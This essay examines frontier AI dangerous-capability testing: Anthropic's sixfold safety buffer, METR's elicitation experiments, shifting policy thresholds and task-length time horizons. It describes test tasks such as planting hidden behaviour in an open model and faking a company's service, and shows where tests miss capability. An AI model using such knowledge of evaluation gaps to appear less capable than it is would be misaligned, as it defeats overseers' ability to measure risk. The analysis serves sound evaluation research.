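Let *D* be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, given the elicitation that the testers used. Anthropic's alarm is set at *D*/6. Suppose a model tests just below the alarm. The next test is not due until effective compute has risen fourfold, to two-thirds of *D*, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of 1.5. If the testers have missed an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute, the enhanced model would then perform like one at 3.3 times *D*, well above the dangerous level.

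Anthropic's sixfold buffer is enough only if the model's growth since the last test, multiplied by the gain from whatever the testers missed, stays below six. A missed enhancement worth a factor of 5 fits within the buffer on the day of a test, but the product reaches six once the model has grown by 20%. Testing at every doubling, as OpenAI planned, would leave a factor of 3 for missed enhancements, which is still not enough. To cover both a fourfold interval between tests and a missed enhancement worth 5, Anthropic would have needed a buffer of 20.

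The calculation describes the worst case, in which a model narrowly passes and then uses up the whole interval. It assumes that the alarm was six times below the danger, which Anthropic aimed for but nobody had measured. It also assumes that an enhancement worth 5 on a published benchmark is worth 5 for replication, and that the testers did not use that enhancement. Many of the enhancements in the survey, including step-by-step reasoning and instruction training, were standard practice by 2023, so a competent test would already have included those gains.

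The remaining enhancements are those that nobody had yet invented or that the testers had not heard of. The retest every three months was meant to address these. Anthropic said its purpose was to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Each retest would use the best techniques then available, so the buffer had to cover only three months of new ideas. That is far easier than covering everything anyone might ever add to the model, and it makes the sum look much less alarming.

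The retest had two weaknesses. It could cover only techniques that Anthropic had learned of and got working, and it helped only if Anthropic could still act on the result. The company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall stolen weights. Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model might survive and spread after later improvements, and said the size of those improvements was hard to estimate. It suggested that it might need a larger buffer at higher safety levels to allow for the pace of such improvements.

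### Was compute the right unit?

Reinforcement learning on long tasks turned out to be the enhancement that mattered most for agents, and effective compute is a poor measure of it. Anthropic's definition covered it in principle, because better fine-tuning was supposed to count towards effective compute. But Anthropic suggested tracking the increase with something like cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can make it a far better agent without improving its text prediction. A company that relied on this measure could improve its agents enormously and never reach the fourfold trigger, so only the calendar would prompt new tests. OpenAI's trigger suited this case better, since its reasoning models would surely count as a major algorithmic breakthrough, although OpenAI itself would decide whether they did.

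A deeper problem with converting agents' gains into compute, as Davidson and colleagues point out, is that a bare language model can't run code or browse the web, however large it is. No amount of extra training compute would let it rent a server, so the compute-equivalent gain from making it an agent has no meaningful value for such a task. Their main scaffolding estimate comes from a programming test that a bare model can also take, and they called their other estimate, a gain of about 400 times on a question-answering test, very uncertain. Anthropic's five tasks all needed a working agent, so nobody could have calculated from bare models whether the alarm threshold was really six times below the dangerous level. That calculation would have required a series of agents of different sizes, all built the same way.

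METR's horizon avoids part of this difficulty because it measures the length of the tasks an agent completes, however the agent improved. But METR had not yet checked that the horizon rose smoothly with compute, and it did not think human completion time was a great measure of a task's difficulty for a model.

It is also unclear how close the models of 2025 came to the hundredfold increase, partly because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Davidson and colleagues used a common estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4. From there, a hundredfold increase would take 2 × 10²⁷ operations through added compute alone, but only 2 × 10²⁶ if the developer's methods had become ten times as efficient. The answer therefore depends mostly on the efficiency factor, which could be modest for predicting text and huge for completing long tasks. A successor could easily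 have been inside the range that Kinniment and colleagues thought their tests might cover if efficiency was measured by text prediction, and far outside it if measured by performance as an agent.

### How the margin was applied to Claude 3

Anthropic first applied its own policy in full to the Claude 3 models in 2024. The *Claude 3 Model Card* describes tests of a version of Opus, the largest model, that refused fewer requests. The testers worked in several rounds, starting with earlier versions of the model and improving their elicitation each time.

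The testers based the tests on the five tasks in the policy. They sometimes used easier versions, reasoning that a model that failed one of these would also fail the full task. For the task of planting hidden behaviour in an open model, they supplied a smaller model and a machine with the necessary chips already installed. Opus got the model running, built a suitable set of training examples, and fine-tuned an even smaller model. But it couldn't fix the errors it hit when training across several chips, and it never produced the hidden behaviour. In another task, Opus built a working fake of Anthropic's service, but it didn't have to register a misspelled web address or run the service there, as the full task required.

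Anthropic reported that Opus was "clearly below" the alarm because it had failed at least three of the five tasks. Three passes would have set off the alarm, so the published result guarantees a gap of only one task. The real gap may have been wider, since the one success that Anthropic described was on a simplified task. But no one knew how much compute, or how good an enhancement, each additional pass would take. On some tasks the testers also stopped before ten tries because the model was making no progress. That is sensible when a model is confused from the start, but it makes a rare success easier to miss.

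Anthropic said the model usually failed because it lacked persistence and creativity, invented facts, could not debug some errors, or made simple mistakes. It thought it could improve its elicitation on the replication tasks with more time, and it relied on the buffer to cover the difference, saying that it had designed the policy "with additional margin in our evaluation thresholds" for this reason. That was a legitimate use of the buffer, but the same factor of six was also supposed to cover the next fourfold increase in compute. Anthropic did not estimate how much its elicitation had missed. If it had missed more than a factor of 1.5, the two together could have exceeded the buffer before the next scheduled increase was complete. Reinforcement learning later improved persistence and debugging, two of the weaknesses Anthropic had named.

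In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic said it was testing models for autonomy before release if they had reached four times the compute of the last model tested.

### Moving the thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Readers soon noticed that the first policy was unclear about what the alarm meant. Anthropic defined ASL-3 autonomy as passing half the tasks, but in the appendix it said it had chosen one-half as a conservative figure to create the buffer. If passing half the tasks was itself the dangerous level, there was no buffer. When Anthropic's later reports spoke of a "yellow line" and a "red line", a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* guessed that the yellow line was the alarm and the red line was ASL-3 itself, at least six times further on. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a reply on the company's behalf called the yellow line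 a difference in terminology and said the definition of the old threshold was a separate question.

Anthropic admitted, in a statement quoted in the same discussion, that it had replaced the five tasks in its testing before it changed the policy. The company said it thought the new tests were stronger, but conceded that the old policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment first. But Anthropic had called the tasks placeholders in the original document and predicted that they would almost certainly change.

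In October 2024 Anthropic changed its autonomy threshold from replication to the ability to carry out AI research and development. Its other main threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To avoid stronger safeguards, a model now had to fall "sufficiently far below" the thresholds, which left the size of the gap to judgement. The ability to do two to eight hours of software work unaided became an earlier checkpoint. In the announcement, which readers reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic gave the reason as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" and said it was drawing on a year's experience of applying the policy.

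OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "Research Categories". OpenAI said these abilities could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. In 2023 it had treated replication in the wild as grounds for halting development.

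Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, allowed interim measures when required safeguards were late, whereas the 2023 policy had called for a pause. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might also have abandoned an early promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before training any ASL-3 model. By then, however, the policy included thresholds for ASL-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. The original promise was also a kind of safety margin, because it meant the next thresholds would be set before a model passed the current ones.

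In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic restructured the policy around regular risk reports, outside reviews, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry, and moved its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, reports that the company replaced hard commitments with goals that it grades in public, partly because no single company can provide some of the safeguards. According to another summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must publish a new discussion of the risks when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last report.

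In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for AI research was the ability to compress two years of progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or only doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic offered a clearer definition in version 3.1.

These are reasonable arguments. The five tasks were rough, and an AI that speeds up AI research may well be a bigger worry than one that rents its own server. But the successive thresholds measure different things at very different levels, from a day's work by one expert to doubling the pace of a whole field, and the changes don't show whether the original sixfold gap was wide enough. METR anticipated this difficulty in its protocol. It expected evaluators to need better tests once a model set off an alarm, and warned that developers would then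 be under intense pressure to design tests that gave the result they wanted. It proposed that independent experts examine the new tests.

### Whether the alarm rang in time

Defenders of the margins can argue that the margins don't have to be accurate to be useful. Anthropic never claimed to know exactly how far its models were from being dangerous. It designed its tests to trigger early, and an early warning works if the company has safeguards ready before a dangerous model arrives, even if every number behind the warning was a guess. Anthropic's record offers some support for this argument. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing the stronger safeguards while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, because it expected that its next models might. The safeguards were in place when it released Claude Opus 4.

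The standard is fair, and the company met it in that case, but those safeguards were a response to worries about biological weapons. The autonomy alarm of 2023 has no such record. Anthropic replaced it in October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models and before agents trained by reinforcement learning were widely available, so it never had to detect the kind of progress it was most likely to miss.

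Someone could still test whether the sixfold buffer was wide enough. At $1,000 per attempt, ten attempts at each of five tasks would cost at most $50,000 per model, a trivial sum for a developer. The testers would need to write equivalent tasks, since the originals are public and may be in newer models' training data. Running these on each Claude model since 2023 would show which was the first to pass three. The buffer was wide enough, whatever the unit, if that model came out well before any model could replicate without help, and too narrow if the two dates are close together.

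## Experiments on how much capability the tests missed

Anthropic had no estimate of what its testers had missed in Claude 3, and few of the papers behind Davidson and colleagues' figures dealt with agents. In March 2024 METR tried to measure directly how much ability such tests miss. It gave the same set of tasks to a series of GPT-4 agents that differed only in what OpenAI, and then METR, had added after pretraining.

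### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The series began with GPT-4's base model, which had only learned to continue text. METR put it in a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python programs, and gave it an example of an agent at work. METR then tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. Finally, it kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a reward model picked one. METR had made the reward model by fine-tuning another copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

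The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game, or estimating an obscure quantity without internet access. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

| Agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

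OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added only eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It also tentatively inferred that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agency, making the model dramatically more capable is not easy.

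If that is right, it counts in favor of the 2023 tests. Kinniment and colleagues used released versions of GPT-4 and Claude, so their agents would already have had most of the easily available gains.

But the true effect could be larger. If the two measurements were independent, margins of six points on each would put the gain from METR's scaffolding between roughly zero and 16 points, and a 16-point gain would raise the basic agent's score by half. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably narrow that range. Even so, the "not significant" result means that METR could not tell a small gain from a fairly large one.

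METR listed reasons why its figures might be too high or too low. It had picked tasks of moderate difficulty, and it had included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at some of them. These choices could exaggerate differences between agents about as capable as that one. But questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the weighted score and cybersecurity 2%, and OpenAI had presumably worked more on answering questions than on anything resembling replication, so easier gains might remain in the dangerous areas. METR also had not tried some obvious techniques, such as using human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that chose the actions, and it expected "substantial headroom to remain".

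METR found that it is easy to make an agent worse by accident. It also ran the same model with two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. Someone who started from AutoGPT would have measured a larger gain from scaffolding than METR did.

### How weak was the base model?

The base model's 5% score is the least reliable of the three figures. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the model and thought that more work would probably raise the score and shrink the gap.

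In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more careful prompting to test six open base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. For each bug, an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Each run began with the first few steps of another model's attempt, which the base model then continued. If the model repeated an action or submitted without changing anything, the program gave it one hint. With no further training, the models fixed between 4% and 39% of the bugs on a single attempt.

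These models are much newer than GPT-4, and "base model" no longer means quite the same thing. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through pretraining. It scored about 10% before its training text included records of agents at work and 27% afterwards, although the developers also lengthened its context window at that stage. GPT-4 learned mostly from text written before late 2021, when hardly any such records existed, so the 10% may be the fairer comparison. It suggests that METR's 5% was low but not absurd.

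### Low scores that came from the test set-up

Better scaffolding can add far more than eight points if the first test was bad. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented Meta's tests of whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers thought they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their current form. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests. Meta had required a single answer with no written reasoning, but Google's version, Project Naptime, let the model reason, use software tools, and check its work over up to 16 steps.

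The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1.00 means that it passed every test. With 20 attempts, the best attempt counts.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same, with more reliable detection of crashes | Not applicable | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better detection) | 0.32 (with better detection) |
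| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Google announced these results as a rise from 0.05, the best score in Meta's paper, to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. Most of the buffer overflow gain came from drawing out more of the model's capability, since the score reached 0.71 on a single attempt. On memory corruption, much of the single-attempt gain came from better crash detection, because Meta's scoring had been missing successes. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the memory corruption tests had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55 when they removed it. Repeated attempts account for much of the remaining gain.

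Weaker models did not always benefit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflow in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. A complicated set of tools helps only a model that is good enough to use them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored low, at 0.26, but this was at least partly because of the prompt, since its score rose to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence stating the task.

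Meta's low scores were therefore a poor measure of the models' abilities, but its practical conclusion held up better. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers, because real programs may have no flaw to find.

### Hacking puzzles for schoolchildren

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it attempted. A later agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, then solved 81 of 85 with a simple agent they had improved over a few weeks. They concluded in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that earlier tests had not shown the full extent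 of the models' abilities.

The 29% and 95% scores are not directly comparable because they come from different models attempting different subsets of the puzzles. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. Its best agent used GPT-4o to choose the actions and o1-preview to write the plan, and had five attempts at each puzzle.

Palisade's own tests of GPT-4o allow a cleaner comparison, with the same model on the same 85 puzzles. In a scaffold close to the original, GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles on the first attempt and 43 within ten attempts. In Palisade's best scaffold, with GPT-4o also writing the plan, it solved 79 within five attempts.

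Some of the answers may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy. In another run, an agent working on one puzzle used a web address that belonged to a different one. The researchers could not determine whether the model had seen the answers in training. But any answers GPT-4o had memorized would also have been available to it in the weaker scaffold, so contamination explains the high scores better than it explains the gap between scaffolds.

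### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

Software engineering has the longest public record of one model being tested with different scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the benchmark's bug reports, ranged from 2.7% with an early program that looked up relevant files for the model to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. This tenfold difference mattered because OpenAI used SWE-bench to help decide whether a model had reached medium risk for autonomy.

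Flawed tasks in the benchmark also made its scores understate ability. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution and 38% for vague descriptions of the problem. OpenAI removed the flawed tasks, erring on the side of removing too many, and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score with its best scaffold rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of that increase could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

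The first set-up for each of the three benchmarks had a serious handicap. Meta's prompt forbade written reasoning. The baseline agent on the hacking puzzles could take ten actions and see only its last five, with the output of each cut to 500 characters. The early SWE-bench program was hardly an agent. METR's basic scaffold had none of these problems, which is probably why METR found so little room for improvement. METR's inference still holds in these cases if "competently fine-tuned" includes having a competent scaffold.

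The 2023 replication agents were much closer to METR's basic agent than to Meta's single-answer test, and Broadley's rebuilt agent gained only about one and a half tasks. These benchmarks provide no evidence that a better scaffold from that period would have made GPT-4 capable of ARA.

### What further training added

METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which accepted examples to imitate and did not offer reinforcement learning (RL). METR therefore based its inference on an experiment without RL, the enhancement that later mattered most. Nobody has published a test of GPT-4 on long tasks before and after RL, so the nearest evidence comes from open models.

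Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in late 2024, is the most useful of these because several teams trained it further. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three such projects on SWE-bench Verified. Training raised the model's score from 6.4% to 38.0% in the first project, from 7.0% to 20.6% in the second and from 14.3% to 40.2% in the third. The starting scores differed because each project used its own set-up, so the choice of set-up alone could double the score. All three teams used a stronger model to help train it. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that the same model reached 61.4% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

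So post-training raised the score of a model that already followed instructions by at least 47 points, without a larger base model. If METR's inference covers this case, it was wrong. One could fairly read METR's words as excluding it, on the grounds that Alibaba had trained the model to write code and had not competently fine-tuned it for agency. But that reading makes the inference much less reassuring, because no developer in 2023 had trained a model thoroughly for long tasks, so the inference would not apply to any model of that time.

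It is harder to say how much of the gain came from RL. *SWE-Master* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.6% after supervised training and 33.4% after RL. That gain of under six points is smaller than METR's scaffolding gain, though here too the imitation stage had come first. The stronger models that such teams imitate have often been trained with RL themselves, so part of what a small model gains by imitation may come indirectly from RL. A frontier developer has no stronger model to imitate and has to get the ability some other way.

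RL can also help even when it doesn't train a model to act over many steps. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that reached 41.0% on the same benchmark. Its developers rewarded it for producing good repairs, but it never ran code or learned from the results, and a fixed procedure guided it through each bug. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar score, 39.0%, for an agent that learned by acting, after initial fine-tuning and more than 100 rounds of RL. The two projects used different methods and scaffolds, so the scores do not show which kind of RL helps more.

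For the largest commercial models, public data cannot separate the causes of the capability gains. Between GPT-4 and the agents of 2025, developers changed the base models, training text, reasoning length, scaffolds and reinforcement learning, and they seldom publish scores from before and after any single change.

### Drawing out an ability or creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between supervised training and RL matters less than whether the training makes existing behaviour more likely or extends what the model can do. Both methods can have either effect. Supervised training on good demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, and RL that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what was already there.

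Evaluators can detect only the first kind of gain in advance. If a model already succeeds occasionally, repeated attempts will reveal it. One of the weaker base models that Qin and colleagues tested fixed 7% of the bugs on a single attempt and 24% within eight attempts, but it fixed no bug all eight times. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would have missed much of what training could make reliable. If training creates a new ability, however, no number of attempts with the old model will reveal it.

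Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that even many retries of an untrained model understate what RL can do on long tasks. The ten attempts per task in Anthropic's first policy could reveal rare successes, but not what a model would learn if rewarded for success.

### Ten days with o1-preview

In 2024, METR got an early look at models trained by RL to reason when it tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. On its tasks for autonomy and AI research, METR found that the two models "did not exceed" the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities.

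METR had several reasons for doubt. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong. METR also had about ten days, which was not enough time to fix everything.

This is hard to reconcile with the March experiment, in which extensive work on the scaffold achieved little. But by then METR had been building agents around GPT-4 for a year, and its basic scaffold already included the easy improvements. It had to start again with o1-preview, which reasoned at length before acting and did not suit agents designed for chatbots. Tests may miss the most capability when a new kind of model arrives, which is also when a developer most wants a quick answer about its safety.

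METR's guidelines from that spring ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve a model's performance dramatically. METR could hardly have declared this for o1-preview. The finding that testing was incomplete was more informative than the comparison with existing models, which would have reassured a reader who saw nothing else.

The o1-preview case favours the view that a new type of model needs new methods of elicitation, and that governments should require a longer testing period before release. If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test a model, a warning based on the test may come after the model is on sale. Those who held this view were answering observers who asked why ten days weren't enough, since an evaluator could presumably connect the new model to its existing system and start the tests.

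### Do commercial scaffolds still help?

METR eventually built a scaffold called Triframe for o1-preview. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR later used it for other reasoning models, alongside a plain ReAct loop.

By then companies were selling elaborate scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and many programmers felt these products had transformed what AI could do. Critics said that without them, METR must be underestimating the models. METR (2026) checked this by comparing two models' time horizons with and without the products. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

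| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial one came out ahead when METR resampled the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A figure of 50% means that the data give no evidence that either scaffold is better. Claude Code made no detectable difference, and Codex looked slightly worse, but not significantly so. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

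The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage. People normally use them interactively, and in METR's fully automated runs GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought its adaptations of both products were rough, and that telling the agents in the prompt not to give up early might make them moderately better. It had not tried the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) barely changed the result, so METR ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation.

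Other evidence suggests that simple scaffolds had become good enough for coding. In July 2025 the maintainers of SWE-bench announced a scaffold of 100 lines of Python that scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. About a year earlier, GPT-4 had needed an elaborate scaffold to reach 28.3% on the Lite version. By 2025, models had largely acquired the skill that the older scaffolds supplied. The maintainers now use the short scaffold, which provides no tools beyond a command line, to compare models on equal terms.

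### The case that agents remain under-elicited

Results differ on other kinds of task. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave the same 139 research and reasoning questions to five recent models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a plain ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On these questions Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, depended most on its scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on theirs.

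The gap is 28 points after Starace removed runs that a software fault had spoiled, but 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Those two scaffolds shared a set of tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a scaffold that makes a model plan and review its work is likely to help more when the model is not already doing so by itself.

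The effect also did not hold across companies. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were six points apart, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's were 17 points apart. Starace concludes that a score from a single scaffold measures the combination of model and scaffold, and that evaluators should try at least one alternative. Trying a second scaffold takes little effort and would have exposed the problem in most of the cases above.

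Starace also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If both scores came from the same version of the model, that would be strong evidence against METR's inference, because Anthropic had certainly fine-tuned the model carefully. But Anthropic released two versions under that name, and the difference between them may explain part of the gap.

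*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents can train small language models by themselves. Two commercial scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, appeared to help their companies' models more than Claude Code helped Anthropic's. METR had found no benefit from Codex, but the two results may not conflict, because the tasks and models differed and *PostTrainBench* ran most of its configurations only once.

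Researchers who think a large reserve of ability remains also argue more generally that companies race to build the next model and spend little time studying the last one. People know far more about getting good work out of language models than they did three years ago, and there is no reason to think they have stopped learning. An evaluator who wants to bound a model's ability has to match everything users and developers will discover in the years it is available. Agents still tend to stop early with much of their budget unused, and telling them that a much better result is possible can make them work more effectively.

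Sceptics answer that RL has already produced most of the easy gains, at least on tasks like those developers train on. METR's engineers worked hard on GPT-4's scaffold and gained less than they would have by waiting six months for better post-training. Commercial scaffolds with far more engineering behind them did not beat METR's. Many sceptics accept that reasoning models revealed latent capability that evaluators had missed, and that agents may still be under-elicited on messy work that is hard to grade, such as running a small business. But they doubt that prompts and tools alone could make last year's model perform like this year's.

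The two camps are partly considering different ways of improving a model. On coding tasks, the evidence favours the sceptics if only prompts and scaffolding can change, but not if the model can also be trained further. With further training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct went from 14% or less to 61.4%, close to what SWE-bench's short scaffold had achieved in mid-2025. Some of that gain came from copying stronger models that did not exist when Alibaba released it, but anyone who has downloaded an old model's weights can do the same.

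Outside evaluators usually cannot measure how much capability their tests missed in a closed model, because they cannot retrain it. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged that further development over the next six months would pose low risk if trends held. METR based that judgement partly on its own tests and partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, elicitation and expected capabilities.

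## GPT-4 and its successors measured by task length

Anyone relying on a 2023 test result in 2025 needed to know how much more capable newer models were than GPT-4. Most benchmarks measure this poorly, because GPT-4 failed nearly all of the harder tasks, its successors soon passed nearly all of them, and a pair of scores such as 3% and 95% gives little idea of how large the difference is. METR instead ordered tasks by how long they take a skilled person and found the length at which each model begins to fail.

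### How METR computes a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies eight hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. METR wrote 66 of the shortest tasks for this suite so that it could also measure models older than GPT-4.

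METR then hired professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

Each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve for each agent:

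*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The fitted parameters are *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and, because the success curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 20% of tasks that take a person about nine hours.

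The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third and always fails about a third, and its results on the rest vary from run to run.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times are for people new to the work, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a good freelancer two hours on their first day. When METR's contractors fixed issues in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

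### From GPT-4 to o3

GPT-4 has a horizon of about 5.4 minutes on this suite. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 25 months after GPT-4, and Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at about 110 minutes. That is a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings, which works out to one every 5.7 months.

Across all the models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-4's 5.4 minutes would have grown to 64 minutes by April 2025, so o3 was only about five months ahead of the trend. The figure for o3 is uncertain. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's estimate as 92 minutes, which would mean the horizon doubled every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and o3.

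Kwa and colleagues fitted the seven-month trend to data that included o3, so a fairer test of extrapolation uses only models that were out when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of two seconds. The horizon doubled 7.3 times in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and another 25 months at that pace gives about 70 minutes. A line fitted through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives about 40 minutes, because GPT-4 was above that line. The first forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the second by a factor of about 3. A forecast of no progress after March 2023 would have been too low by a factor of 20.

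Nobody could have drawn that trend line in 2023. Several writers had already suggested comparing AI with people by the length of their tasks, but there was no task suite for doing so, and the short tasks behind GPT-2's two-second horizon did not exist. METR's example protocol of March 2024 contained a formula for a horizon but no series of past models to extrapolate from. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supplied that series a year later and introduced the measure to the public. It would therefore be unfair to blame evaluators for ignoring the trend, though anyone who treated the 2023 results as settled was still betting that there was no trend.

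METR's protocol treated a horizon below one hour as very unlikely to mean catastrophe. GPT-4's horizon was one-eleventh of that. At seven months per doubling, later models would have reached an hour in March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. o3 passed the hour a month after that, if the protocol's horizon and the later measure are roughly comparable. Anthropic's alarm used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and METR's estimates first passed two hours with GPT-5 in August 2025. The alarm needed only one success in ten tries, so an earlier model in the series would probably have set it off. A horizon that doubles every 5.7 months grows by 44% in three months, the interval between Anthropic's retests, which is much less than it would grow between annual tests.

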